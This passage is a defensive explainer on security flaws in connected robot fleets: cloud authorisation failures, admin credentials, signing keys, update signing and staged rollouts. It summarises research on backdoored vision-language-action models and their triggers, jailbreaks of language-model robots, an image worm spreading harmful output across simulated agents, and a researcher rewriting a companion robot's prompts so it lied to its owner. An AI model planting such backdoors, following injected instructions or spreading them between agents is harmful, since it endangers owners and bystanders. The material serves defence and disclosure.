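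### Laws against universal passwords

Some governments have made shared passwords illegal. In the United Kingdom, rules under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have applied to consumer connected products since 29 April 2024. Each password must be unique to the product or chosen by the user. A maker may not derive unique passwords from serial numbers unless it uses an accepted method of encryption or keyed hashing, a calculation that mixes the number with a secret key. This restriction matters for companies like Yarbo, which said in May that it would derive device passwords from each robot's identity. Without a secret key in the calculation, anyone who worked out the formula could compute the password of any robot whose serial number they knew. If the maker does use a key, that key can open the whole fleet, but the maker can keep it on its own servers.

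The British rule has no exception for passwords that owners never see, so a shared root password for maintenance appears to break it as clearly as a shared password printed in the manual. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* describes a home robot with a hidden login of this kind. An attacker already on the home's Wi-Fi could use its default administrator password to reach the camera and microphone.

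The rules' definition of "password" excludes cryptographic keys and the PINs that devices use to pair over links such as Bluetooth. Unitree's fixed Bluetooth keys would therefore fall outside the ban, although they worked like a universal password. The factory password on Hookii's broker probably falls outside it too, because it protected the maker's server rather than the product. Robots made only for businesses are also generally exempt, so the rules don't cover most warehouse fleets.

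The gap exists partly because Britain chose not to adopt all of ETSI EN 303 645, the European technical standard its password rule comes from. The standard also forbids secrets hard-coded in a device's source code and requires the keys that protect its communication with online services to be unique to each device. Those two provisions, which the British rules omit, would cover much of what Makris and CAI found. California's law, in force since 2020, is looser. It requires "reasonable" security, and for logins from outside the local network, a unique preset password or one that the user must set before first use meets that requirement.

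The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to apply from December 2027, is broader. It requires makers of products with digital elements, including products for businesses, to protect them against unauthorised access and to sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. These duties are not limited to passwords, so a maker could breach the Act by selling robots with a fixed key that researchers have already published, such as the one Makris published for Unitree's robots.

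## Cloud tokens and administrator accounts that reach every robot

A maker can give every robot its own secret, comply with Britain's password rule and still leave the whole fleet open to attack. If the servers check that a credential is genuine but not which robots its holder may see or command, an attacker who owns one robot can use its credential to reach the others, without stealing anything.

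The control service has to make this second check on every request, in every part that accepts requests: the broker, the web interface behind the phone app and the support staff's tools. Security engineers call a missing check broken object-level authorisation. Ordinary testing can easily miss the flaw because the maker's app requests access only to the user's own robot, so it works the same with or without the check. The difference appears when somebody writes another program that requests access to a stranger's robot.

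Valid credentials are also easy to get, since anyone can buy a robot and many services offer free accounts. Hackaday (2026) reports that since June, Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, and the security company Permiso have seen AI agents open accounts on sites with public registration, usually while probing those sites for weaknesses. A broker that admits only registered customers therefore keeps out few determined people.

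### DJI's robot vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, the engineer whose token opened thousands of DJI's Romo vacuums in February 2026, wanted to steer his own with a PlayStation controller. According to DroneXL, he used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, to work out how DJI's app communicates with its servers, and then wrote his own client. When he connected with his own vacuum's token, DJI's broker correctly accepted it but didn't limit which topics he could read.

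In nine minutes, his program catalogued about 6,700 vacuums. It collected more than 100,000 messages, or about 15 per vacuum, according to the training company AI CERTs. The vacuums regularly report their state, and the broker sent him a copy of each report, so he did not have to search for them. The count therefore includes only vacuums that were connected at the time, and DJI may have sold many more.

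Most news outlets rounded the number up to 7,000. AI CERTs also reports over 10,000, which includes other DJI products. All three figures count devices he could access, not homes he looked into.

For each vacuum, the access covered the live camera, the microphone and a floor plan of the home. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* describes how the hobby coder used a 14-digit serial number to find the robot of a journalist at The Verge. From another country, he could tell that it was cleaning the living room with its battery at 80%, and he produced an accurate map of the house. Encrypting the connections does not prevent this, because the encryption ends at the broker, which passes the readable message to every subscriber it accepts.

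There is less public evidence that he could command the vacuums. In The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Azdoufal says that he could steer them remotely as well as look and listen through them, and that he had tried this with a friend. His claim is plausible, since a broker that doesn't restrict which topics clients read may well not restrict which topics they publish to. But reports that thousands of vacuums "responded" to him mainly show that their messages reached him. Azdoufal, a researcher, discovered the problem by accident and reported it, so the incident was not an attack.

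Accounts of the repair conflict. According to Particle.news' *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*, DJI says it identified the fault itself in late January, and the company patched its servers in early February after Azdoufal's disclosure. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that The Verge alerted DJI and that DJI now calls the issue "resolved". But TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that the flaw was not fully fixed and that DJI was still working on it. These statements may refer to different dates or different faults, since DJI could have closed the broker to wildcard subscriptions and still had related weaknesses to repair. Owners could not check any of this because the fault was on DJI's servers.

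### A certificate from one Shark vacuum

SharkNinja's vacuums identify themselves to the broker with certificates, which are harder to steal and reuse than a password. But Tom's Hardware reports that the company never restricted each certificate to the vacuum that carried it. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 extracted one from his own vacuum and could then read messages from the whole fleet and publish commands to any device on the same broker.

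SharkNinja rents its broker from AWS, which divides its cloud into regions, each a group of data centres serving one part of the world. The certificate worked only within its region, which limited how many vacuums an attacker could reach, but a region can serve more than a million.

A second weakness made the first much worse. For each device, AWS keeps a document in the cloud that records its state and settings, and the vacuum reads changes from it. Software on the vacuum ran the text in one field of this document as a system command with full privileges. Together, the two faults gave anyone with one suitable certificate complete control of other people's vacuums. A proper policy on the broker would have prevented one vacuum's certificate from writing to another's document. Even without that policy, an intruder would probably have been limited to the vacuum's normal functions if the software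 had not run the field as a command.

The researcher showed this only on vacuums he had bought. He used the flaw to get a command line on a different model, the Shark IQ Robot Vacuum XL, and opened its camera feed. This was stronger evidence of control than Azdoufal had for the Romo, but it came from far fewer machines.

The published totals are much larger. Over 24 hours in one AWS region, he saw traffic from 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices, or 44%, answered a command probe in a way that indicated they support remote commands. Neither figure is a count of vacuums that he or anyone else took over. The remaining 56% are not necessarily safe, since a vacuum may not have answered because it was offline.

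He also did not know how many certificates had the faulty policy. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* quotes him as saying that it is difficult to estimate how many devices the flaw affects, and even harder to find which ones carry certificates that can publish to others. He concluded only that "a very large number" are affected. The number of faulty certificates hardly matters to owners, because even if only one vacuum in a thousand carried one, an attacker would need to find just one such vacuum to send commands to all the others in the region.

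According to CyberInsider, SharkNinja acknowledged the report in March 2026 but had not fixed the flaw when the researcher published it on 13 July, after the usual 90-day wait. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) dates the repair to 20 July. On 24 July, the company told the review site Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).

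SharkNinja took about four months to act on a private report and one week to act on a public one. Publication probably hastened the repair, though it also gave attackers a week to use the details. If the company tightened only the cloud policy, the vacuums may still run any text that arrives in the command field through the proper channel. Someone who took over SharkNinja's own account could then use that channel to run commands on the vacuums.

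### GL.iNet: attackers exploit the flaw

Azdoufal and tokay0 were researchers, but attackers have also exploited a similar flaw. Their target in November 2026 was not a robot maker but GL.iNet, a Chinese company that sells KVMs, which let someone operate a computer remotely as if sitting at its keyboard. GL.iNet (2026) disclosed that an unauthorised party had exploited its cloud management service to install malicious software on some of these devices.

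Hackaday, citing the company's account, traces the attack to the MQTT broker of GoodCloud, the management service. An attacker with a single GL.iNet device on the service could forge messages to another customer's device if they knew or guessed its MAC address, the number that identifies a device's network hardware. That requirement is weak protection because the first half of the address normally identifies the manufacturer, which leaves about 16.8 million combinations for the second half. A program that could try 1,000 a second would get through them in under five hours.

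As with Shark, the broker's error was one of two. The other was in a networking module on the routers, which passed commands from these messages to the operating system unchecked, with root privileges, according to Ernicke's *GL.iNet GoodCloud*. Switching that module off did not help. Researchers cited in Cybernews' *Hackers infect GL.iNet routers and KVMs with malware* say the routers had been vulnerable since December 2024.

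GL.iNet has not said how many devices the attackers reached. The best numbers come from RemoteToHome Consulting, a GL.iNet partner that manages the company's routers for clients. It checked 199 routers and found signs of intrusion on 166, according to Help Net Security's *GL.iNet cloud compromise hits routers and KVMs, older backdoors also found* (2026). The attackers had opened a remote command line on 24 and run a command on another 93. The other 49 had an older backdoor that may be unrelated to the November attack. Someone had installed it in batches since September 2025, and nobody has identified how.

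That leaves 117 routers, or 59% of the sample, with evidence that points to the November attack. The share among all GL.iNet customers is probably much lower. RemoteToHome warned that its sample was not random, because almost all the routers had GoodCloud switched on and it could check only those that were online.

GL.iNet fixed the broker on the day it discovered the attack, but removing malware from the devices required new firmware. The company told owners they could keep their settings when they installed it, yet Hackaday reports that on one KVM, an upgrade that kept settings also preserved the password file and login keys. The attackers could have copied every key and password stored on a router, and reinstalling the software does not invalidate them. RemoteToHome advised owners to cancel those credentials with the services that accept them.

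A robot maker can add a missing check to its server in hours, but that ends the incident only if nobody has used the gap. If an intruder has already run commands on the robots, the maker also has to clean each one, and some will be offline.

Experienced manufacturers can have this flaw in their products too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49186* (2026) describes an Acer mobile router whose internal broker did not restrict access by topic, so any client could list hidden devices or publish false commands.

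### Accounts that are supposed to reach everything

A missing permission check can also give an ordinary account an administrator's powers. In August 2025 a researcher known as BobDaHacker disclosed such a flaw at Pudu Robotics, a Chinese maker of robots that carry food in restaurants and supplies in hospitals. Pudu's management interface required a valid token but did not properly check what its holder was entitled to do, so someone with an ordinary token could give tasks to other customers' robots or change their settings. An attacker could have sent dishes to the wrong table or medicine to the wrong hospital ward. Pudu did not respond to the researcher's first messages, but it replied and repaired the flaw after BobDaHacker contacted large restaurant companies that use the robots.

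Pudu could fix this by adding the missing check. But the check would not stop a thief using a real administrator's account, because that account has the required permissions. Such accounts may belong to support staff who help customers with lost passwords, or to engineers who may have to stop a faulty model everywhere.

Two carmakers show how this can happen even when the check on each vehicle works. In both companies' apps, a customer's token opens that customer's car. Security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry targeted the login system that issues the tokens. The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026) explains that both brands used an identity platform called ForgeRock, which has a separate administration console. The supplier tells operators to remove or protect the console before going live, but it was still on these servers,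 with "admin" as both username and password. A firewall was supposed to hide the console, but the researchers bypassed it.

From the console, they could run their own programs on the server that held both brands' customer records. They changed the email address and password of a test account, signed in through the normal app and received genuine tokens. They then unlocked a car and started its engine while its owner stood next to it.

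The researchers wrote that they could have opened a session for any customer on those servers. They ran the vehicle commands only on cars they owned or had permission to use. A session gave them the same powers as the owner's app. Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password* lists these as locking and unlocking the car, starting and stopping the engine, sounding the horn, flashing the lights and tracking the car. None of these commands steers the car, but many robots accept driving commands from their apps, so the same access to a robot maker's login system could be more dangerous.

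Owners would have had trouble noticing, because the new password did not sign them out of the app and the researchers could redirect the account's alerts to their own phone. Both carmakers fixed the flaw about two hours after the researchers reported it. Neither of the researchers' write-ups says whether anyone else had used it before.

Shah found another route through the Australian systems of one of the companies. According to iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles*, the company had left administrator credentials in a file that came with every download of its Android app. It had intended them for a test system, but they also worked on the live one. Starting from a number plate, Shah and Curry could identify the car and its owner, take over the account and obtain a token that unlocked the car. The credentials were exposed in much the same way as Yarbo's shared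 login, which anyone could get by taking the app apart, and they gave administrator access.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* dates this Australian research to July 2026 and notes that Shah's post gives no date for the repair. iTnews, which interviewed Shah, reports that the company fixed the flaw within hours. The two researchers published their findings in early November.

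Separating test systems from live ones would have stopped the Australian attack at that step, and changing a default password would have stopped the American one. But the same kind of failure has occurred elsewhere, so carelessness at these two companies may not fully explain it. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes a flaw that he and Shah found in Subaru's administration panel in November 2024. The flaw gave them access to all vehicles and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan. With a driver's surname and postcode, an attacker could have started the car remotely or seen where it had been over the past year, to within five metres.

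The following year, a researcher found a way to create a "national admin" account in another carmaker's system for dealers. InfoconDB's talk abstract *Unexpected Connections* describes a function for impersonating other users that bypassed their two-factor authentication. Functions like this help support staff see what a customer sees, but they also let an intruder with administrator access get around the customer's second factor, which still protects against strangers who have the customer's password.

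All these car cases were research, and the companies run their systems differently. Still, they suggest that a fleet's protection depends on its least protected administrative tool, which may belong to a dealer network or an outside supplier.

### Why a key that issues tokens is worth more than any token

Many control services use tokens that the login server signs when a customer signs in. Other servers check the signature and expiry time, usually without contacting the login server again. This lets a large service handle many requests quickly, but it also means those servers would accept tokens that a thief forged with a stolen signing key.

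A thief who steals a token cannot alter it, because changing a single character makes the signature invalid. A token that covers one robot until three o'clock therefore gives the thief access to only that robot, and only until then. A thief who has the signing key can write new tokens for any robot, or for an administrator, with any expiry time the servers will accept.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots, and each token gives access to one robot for an hour. A token stolen at a random moment has half an hour left on average, so it gives the thief half a robot-hour of access. If someone steals the signing key instead and the maker takes 30 days to notice, the thief has access to all 1,000 robots for 720 hours, or 720,000 robot-hours. That is more than a million times as much access, even though each token still lasts only an hour.

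Forged tokens are also hard to notice and to cancel. A thief can create them without contacting the login server, so its records lack the entry that signing in with a stolen password would leave. The maker can't find forged tokens among those it issued, so to cancel them it has to replace the signing key and make every server reject the old one. This also invalidates all the genuine tokens signed with that key, so every owner and robot that relied on them needs a new one at about the same time.

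Shah and Curry controlled accounts for which the carmakers' login servers issued tokens, so they did not need to steal a signing key. While an intrusion lasts, such access can be as useful as the key, but a copied key still works after the maker has removed the intruder from its servers.

| What the thief holds | What it opens | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| One owner's token | That owner's robots, if the servers check ownership | The token's expiry or cancellation |
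| An administrator's password | Whatever the account may do, often on every robot | A new password and the cancellation of existing tokens |
| Control of the login server | Any account for which the server can issue tokens | Removal of the intruder and cancellation of the tokens obtained |
| A copy of the signing key | Any account whose tokens the key can sign | Replacement of the key on every server that trusts it |

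The kind of signature determines how many places a thief can steal the signing key from. With a key pair, only the login server needs the private key, and the other servers check tokens with the public one. Some systems use a single secret for both signing and checking, so any machine that can check a token can also forge one. *Cudy router flaws could allow root command execution* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a small-scale case in a home router, the Cudy WR3000. Cipher Security Labs found that an attacker could recover a fixed signing secret from the firmware and forge logins to the router's own message broker. A robot maker that put the signing secret for its central broker in its firmware would repeat the mistake Yarbo made with its root password.

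Makers can keep a signing key in hardware that signs on request but never releases the key. An attacker then cannot steal the key, but may still be able to send the hardware signing requests. An attack on Microsoft in November 2026 shows the problem, though the stolen credential was for software packages, not tokens. According to Hackaday's account of research by the security company Wiz, the attacker appears to have stolen a certificate and key for the internal service that signs and publishes Microsoft's packages. That was enough to make the service publish two malicious versions of a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents.

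Microsoft had a second barrier, which blocked the attacker's first attempt because it came from an address outside the company's network. The attacker tried again from an address that Microsoft owned and succeeded. Such an address may not have been hard to get, because Microsoft rents out computers in its own data centres. The packages were available for about an hour. Wiz identified three real victims in the stolen data it could see, but there may have been more, because the site that collected the data kept only 50 requests.

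## One model or update for the whole fleet

The two malicious Microsoft packages reached developers whose computers fetched a new version from the usual place and ran it. The developers had not lost a password or a key. Robots load files from their maker in much the same way, so someone who alters the files at the source doesn't need any robot's credential. A robot that has its own certificate and reads only its own topics can still run an altered file because the file came from the right server.

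### What a fleet loads from its maker

Besides the familiar software updates, a robot that runs on AI depends on a model, on standing instructions that tell a language model how to behave, and often on a memory of earlier tasks or conversations. In Nagaraja and colleagues' language-model robot, each request to the model contains the user's task, a description of the scene, saved notes from earlier steps, and text from a store of prompts and safety rules. Another store lists the robot's skills and their limits. An intruder who edits one of these stores can change what the robot does without altering the model or stealing a login.

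How many robots an intrusion affects depends on what the robots share. A memory normally belongs to one robot or owner, so an intruder has to alter each one separately. But a whole product line usually shares the same standing instructions and model.

A change on a server takes effect at the next request, while an altered file spreads only as fast as the robots install it. The server is also much easier to fix than the robots, as with the flaws at Unitree and GL.iNet.

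### Energize Lab's companions

The Chinese company Energize Lab makes palm-sized companion robots called Eilik and Eiliko. In October 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, who had found the flaw in DJI's vacuums, published an investigation of them. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* explains that the robot sends its owner's speech to servers in Beijing. Software there transcribes the speech, passes the text to Alibaba's language model Qwen, and returns the reply in a synthetic voice.

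Azdoufal found that all the app's server addresses used unencrypted connections and that some of the systems required no login. He could use them to switch a robot to an AI model of his choice, replace its voice and rewrite the instructions that set its personality. The robot could not detect this because it only plays the audio it receives. Azdoufal says an owner would see no sign of it either.

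Sean Hollister of The Verge bought an Eiliko in August to test the claims. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Hollister talked to the robot for ten minutes and that Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. Azdoufal then altered the robot's memory and the way its language model responded. The robot called Hollister Martha, told him his parents had died in a car accident and insisted that the Earth was flat. It still warned him not to get into a stranger's car, so some safeguards had survived, but in a later test it gave him sexually explicit commands.

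These tests involved very few robots. Cybernews mentions devices in English and French, and TechSpot describes changes to Hollister's own robot. The figure of 68,000 is an estimate of the whole active fleet. According to internal company data that Azdoufal obtained, Energize Lab had built about 171,000 robots, owners had registered roughly 74,500, and between 61,500 and 68,000 had connected to the cloud in the past year. Azdoufal says an attacker could have changed all of them at once, but neither article describes a test of this.

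His claim is plausible, because the robots depend on the same servers and he could change the settings without logging in. "Simultaneously" is probably too strong, because many of the robots that connected during the year would have been switched off at any given moment. But the altered settings would have stayed on the server, and a robot left unused for months would have used them the next time its owner spoke to it. By contrast, a command sent through a message broker often misses robots that are offline.

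The reports also disagree about how many conversations were exposed. Cybernews gives about 8.3 million and TechSpot 13 million. Both numbers come from Azdoufal's access to the company's systems, and neither article explains the difference. The database may have grown between the two counts, which would require about 69 more conversations from each of 68,000 robots. That would take over two months at one conversation a day, but only a few days if the system records every question and answer as a separate conversation. The larger count may also include more databases or products. Adding the two counts would very likely count some conversations twice, and 8.3 million is the safer minimum.

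Neither number measures how many people were affected. Cybernews also reports 103,956 household internet addresses for the Eiliko line, which is more than the number of active robots, probably because home connections change addresses. Cybernews attributes the conversations to both Eilik and Eiliko, but Gulf News' *Why desktop robots are learning to show personality* reports that, according to the maker's feature information, Eilik does not support AI or voice interaction. Most of the conversations therefore probably came from Eiliko.

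Energize Lab was slow to respond. Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* reports that long after Azdoufal's 72-hour deadline, 42 of the 44 problems he could check remotely were still open. On 15 October, nine of the flaws received public identifiers, and four of those were rated critical. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta*, the company later apologised, closed outside access, disabled the interface for changing replies and suspended the long-term memory feature. It could make all these changes on its servers.

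One of the nine flaws was in the robots themselves, which downloaded updates without any verification, according to Clubic. This could have become much more serious, because someone else had already broken into one of the company's servers. Cybernews says Energize Lab shared the server with two Pakistani organisations, and that attackers had installed malicious software on it in March 2026 through the website of a college in Rawalpindi. Azdoufal, a researcher, described those attackers as "one permission check away from replacing the firmware", but found no evidence that they had replaced it.

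### Backdoors in models that move robots

A backdoor in a model is much harder to find than altered instructions, which an engineer can read and see are wrong. The model works normally until a certain trigger appears in its input, then behaves as the attacker intended. Gong and colleagues distinguish this from a tampered software package, such as a trojanised copy of SROS2, the security tools for a widely used robot operating framework. An inspector can search a package for suspicious code, but nobody can reliably recognise a backdoor by reading the millions or billions of numbers that make up a model.

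*BadVLA*, a 2025 paper by Zhou, Tie and colleagues, studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Its main experiments used OpenVLA, a public model, to control a simulated robot arm that moves household objects. The attack's triggers included a small block of pixels in the camera image and a visible object such as a mug.

To plant the backdoor, Zhou and colleagues first trained the part of the model that processes images to represent any scene with the trigger very differently from the same scene without it. They then froze that part and trained the rest on ordinary tasks. The finished model handled normal scenes almost as well as before, but when the trigger appeared, the rest of the model received a representation it had not been trained to use, and the arm moved incorrectly. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and it still worked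 after the model was trained further on other tasks.

Success here means that the arm failed at its task, a weaker result than making it do something the attacker chose. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, another 2025 paper, reports the stronger result. The attackers added training demonstrations in which the simulated robot pursued a different goal when a particular object was present. The trained model achieved the attackers' goal in 97% of cases when the object appeared, with no loss of performance when it was absent.

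Neither result shows how often such a backdoor would work on real robots in a busy warehouse, where lighting, camera angles and clutter vary more than in a simulator. The attacker also needs access to the training process or its data. This is plausible because a robot maker can save a lot of money by starting from a public model and training it further with its own robots. If the backdoor survives this training, as it did in *BadVLA*, the maker will copy it into every robot it sells.

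The kind of trigger determines whether the robots fail together. If the trigger is a mug, someone has to put one in front of each camera, so the attacker causes one incident at a time. A logo on a popular drinks can would set off robots in many places, but at unpredictable moments. To affect the whole fleet at once, the attacker needs an input that all the robots receive together, such as a phrase in an instruction that the control service sends to every robot, or the date if it is included in the model's input.

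### The same weakness in every copy

Robots that share a model also share its unintended flaws. Robey and colleagues used a program to search for wordings that make language-model-controlled robots ignore their safety rules, a technique known as jailbreaking. They found wordings that worked on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled research robot, and on Unitree's Go2 robot dog. An attacker who finds a wording that works on one robot can try it on every other robot with the same model and instructions.

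A planted fault and an ordinary weakness can cause the same accident, but they need different defences. If an attacker replaces a finished model file, the maker can detect the change by comparing the robot's copy with the approved one. This comparison can't reveal an ordinary weakness, or a backdoor that was already in the public model the maker started from, because the approved copy contains them too.

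A maker that hires people to attack its own robots has a fair chance of finding an ordinary weakness, because they use the same methods as outside attackers. They can easily miss a backdoor, because its trigger can be an arbitrary object or phrase that no tester would think to try. If a robot passes ten thousand tests, the maker has decent evidence about how it handles common situations but almost none that it is free of backdoors.

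One problem can also lead to the other. Unitree's fixed Bluetooth key was an ordinary weakness, but Andreas Makris warned in ZME Science's *Cybersecurity experts say these humanoid robots secretly send data to China* that an intruder could use it to implant a trojan. Fixing the key afterward would not remove the trojan.

Using several different models in a fleet would limit both problems, though less than one might expect from the number of models, because two products with different names may come from the same public model, and jailbreaks for one language model often work on others. The operator would also have to test and maintain every model.

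### Harmful instructions that pass between robots

A language model receives both instructions and information as text. If robots report to one another in ordinary sentences, a compromised robot can put an instruction in its report, and the next robot's model may follow it. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which one compromised robot passed harmful intent to others run by language models. The experiment shows that robots can spread such an instruction without sharing a password, but a single experiment is weak evidence of how far it would spread in a working fleet.

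Better numbers exist for software agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a model that can read both images and text. They put an altered image into one agent's memory and let the agents talk in random pairs. An agent that held the image tended to show it to its partner, which then stored it too. The image also made the agents produce harmful output. After 27 to 31 rounds of conversation, almost all of the million agents held the image.

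The simulation favoured the attack because every agent ran the same model, any agent could meet any other, and they all exchanged images from memory. In a warehouse, most robots have no reason to talk to most others. The worm model for Unitree's robots also applies here, if c is the number of conversations a robot has each day and p is the chance that the message infects the other robot. A shared model makes p similar for every robot, so a message that works well on one works about as well on the others.

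Operators can lower p by restricting what robots may tell each other. VDA 5050's state messages have fixed fields for position, battery charge and so on, which leave little room for a persuasive sentence. Using only fixed fields gives up some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive for coordination. Cleaning an infected robot takes longer than with an ordinary worm, because the instruction may be stored in the robot's memory as a note about what another robot said, and the operator has to find and delete it. Movement limits in the robot itself would reduce the harm any such message could do.

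### Signing an update

Signing is a well-developed defence for software and model files. The maker calculates a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. Each robot holds the matching public key. After downloading the file, the robot recalculates the hash, uses the public key to check the signature, and refuses to install the file if the check fails. An intruder on Energize Lab's download server could still have replaced the firmware, but robots with this check would have rejected it, provided the signing key was not on the same server.

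A signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the file is safe. Much then depends on one key, which is hard to protect if an automated system uses it every day to send updates. In the Microsoft case, the publishing service itself signed the malicious packages, so the attacker didn't have to break the signature.

Uptane, an open framework that US researchers designed for cars, addresses this by dividing the work between two servers. The image repository lists every file the maker has approved. People sign this list with keys kept offline, which is practical because new releases are infrequent. The director repository selects which files each vehicle should install. It has to respond to vehicles all day, so its keys are online and easier to steal.

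Each repository also divides signing among four roles. The root role lists the keys that are valid for the other roles, so the maker can replace a stolen key. The targets role signs the list of files with their hashes and lengths. The snapshot role records which lists belong together, so an attacker can't combine parts of different releases. The timestamp role signs a short statement of what is newest, which expires quickly.

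A robot that used Uptane would install an update in these steps:

1. Its main computer reports which versions the robot's various computers are running. The director replies with a signed list of the files that this robot should install.
2. The main computer obtains the current time from a source it can verify and fetches the signed lists from both repositories. It checks that enough valid keys have signed each list, that none has expired, and that no version number is lower than the last one it saw.
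3. It compares the director's list with the image repository's. The hash and length of each file must be the same in both.
4. It downloads the files, checks their hashes and passes them to the other computers, such as the motor controllers, which check them again. Controllers with little computing power may check only the director's signature.

To install new malicious software across the fleet, an attacker normally needs both control of the director and the image repository's offline keys. An attacker who controls only the director can withhold updates or choose an unsuitable file from the approved ones, but the main computer will reject a file that the image repository does not list. The stolen keys alone let an attacker approve a malicious file, but the director will not tell any robot to install it.

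### Several signatures, and no way back to old versions

Uptane also lets the maker require several signatures for one role. Suppose three employees each hold a key and any two must sign. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least two are stolen that year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The maker can also lose one of the three keys and still release updates.

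The assumption of independence is doubtful here, as it was for the robots. If a tenth of the risk comes from a common cause that exposes all three keys, the chance rises to about 0.12%, roughly four times the figure for independent keys. If all three employees sign whatever the same build server produces, an attacker who controls that server doesn't need any keys. The second signature adds real protection only if the second person checks something independently, for example by building the software on another machine and comparing the hashes.

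Finding a flaw in software does not invalidate its signature, so an attacker could offer robots an old, correctly signed release with a known flaw. To prevent this, each robot stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. An attacker can also try to keep robots on their present version by hiding the new one. Because the timestamp expires quickly, a robot that cannot get a fresh one can detect that its information is out of date.

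Protection against old versions causes a problem when a new release turns out to be bad and the maker wants its robots to go back to the previous one. The maker can publish the old code again under a higher version number, but this requires new signatures and takes time. Some designs keep the previous version in a second area of storage so that a robot that fails to start can return to it. The maker has to limit this to the last version or so, or attackers could use it to reinstall versions with known vulnerabilities.

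These measures would have only partly protected Energize Lab's robots. Signed updates would have protected the firmware, but Azdoufal changed the robots' replies by changing settings on a server, without the robots installing anything. A maker could also have its servers load only instruction text and model settings that two people have signed. Memory is harder to protect with signatures because it changes with every conversation and nobody can approve each entry. To protect memory, the maker depends on ordinary checks of who may write to which owner's record.

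### What staging saves

If a bad release passes the signature checks, the maker can still limit the damage by sending it to a few robots first. In a fleet of 1,000, a first stage of 1% is ten robots. If the update disables each of them as soon as it is installed, the maker loses ten robots and stops the release before it reaches the other 990.

Less obvious faults can get past the first stage. If each robot independently has a chance f of showing the fault during the trial, the chance that at least one of n robots shows it is 1 − (1 − f)^n. The table compares a first stage of ten robots with a later stage of 100.

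| Chance that one robot shows the fault during the trial | Chance of seeing it among 10 robots | Chance of seeing it among 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0%, because the trigger comes later | 0% | 0% |

A second stage is therefore useful, because ten robots are too few to reveal a fault that appears in one robot out of a hundred. The figures hold only if somebody notices the fault. A robot that stops working is easy to notice, but one that secretly sends its camera images elsewhere may appear to work normally.

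The last row is the attacker's best choice. Suppose the maker sends an update to ten robots on 1 March, to 100 more on 4 March and to the rest on 8 March, but the altered software does nothing harmful until 1 April. Both trials find no problem because the harmful behaviour hasn't been triggered yet. On 1 April all 1,000 robots fail together, so the staged rollout protects none of them. A backdoored model that misbehaves only when it encounters a rare object or phrase passes the trials for the same reason.

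Longer trials help only if they outlast the delay, which the attacker chooses. They also slow down security fixes. If the maker waited a month after each of the first two stages, 890 robots would wait two months for each fix, and in the meantime attackers could study the new version to see what it repaired.

The maker can catch some date triggers by testing the update with the clock set forward, but this does not reveal a trigger that depends on an object or a phrase. It can also keep a tenth of the fleet on the previous release. Those 100 robots would lack the latest fixes, but they would still work on 1 April and may be enough for the most important jobs.

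In Uptane, the director decides which robot gets which file, so it controls the stages of a rollout. An attacker who takes over the director can skip the stages and send an approved but faulty release to every robot at once. Makers also need a way to skip the stages when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and anyone who takes over an administrator account with that power can use it to send a malicious update.

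## Binding a credential to a single robot

A signature stops an attacker from altering an update, but a thief can use a stolen token without altering it. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which servers accept from anyone who presents them. To use a key-bound token, the client has to prove that it holds a particular private key, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it.

Tokens leak easily because a client has to send them to the servers it uses. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a compromised server that collects the tokens it receives and presents them to other servers. Software bugs have also exposed tokens in ways their issuers did not foresee.

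### From the factory to the first command

A maker could give robot 0001 a key-bound token in five steps.

1. In the factory, a secure chip on the robot's main board generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside. A common standard for such chips is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM).
2. The robot sends its serial number and public key to the maker's certificate authority, the system that issues certificates, and signs this request with the private key. The authority checks the request against the production records and signs a certificate for robot 0001.
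3. When the owner switches the robot on, it opens an encrypted connection to the control service and presents its certificate. It also signs a record of the messages exchanged so far, which include a random number the server has just chosen. The server verifies this signature with the public key in the certificate.
4. The login server issues a token that contains a hash of the robot's certificate or public key.
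5. The robot presents the token to the broker or another server and proves again that it holds the private key. That server checks that the key matches the hash in the token.

The connection in step 3 uses mutual TLS, in which the client and server both prove their identities. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic, normally only the server does.

### Two standards for key-bound tokens

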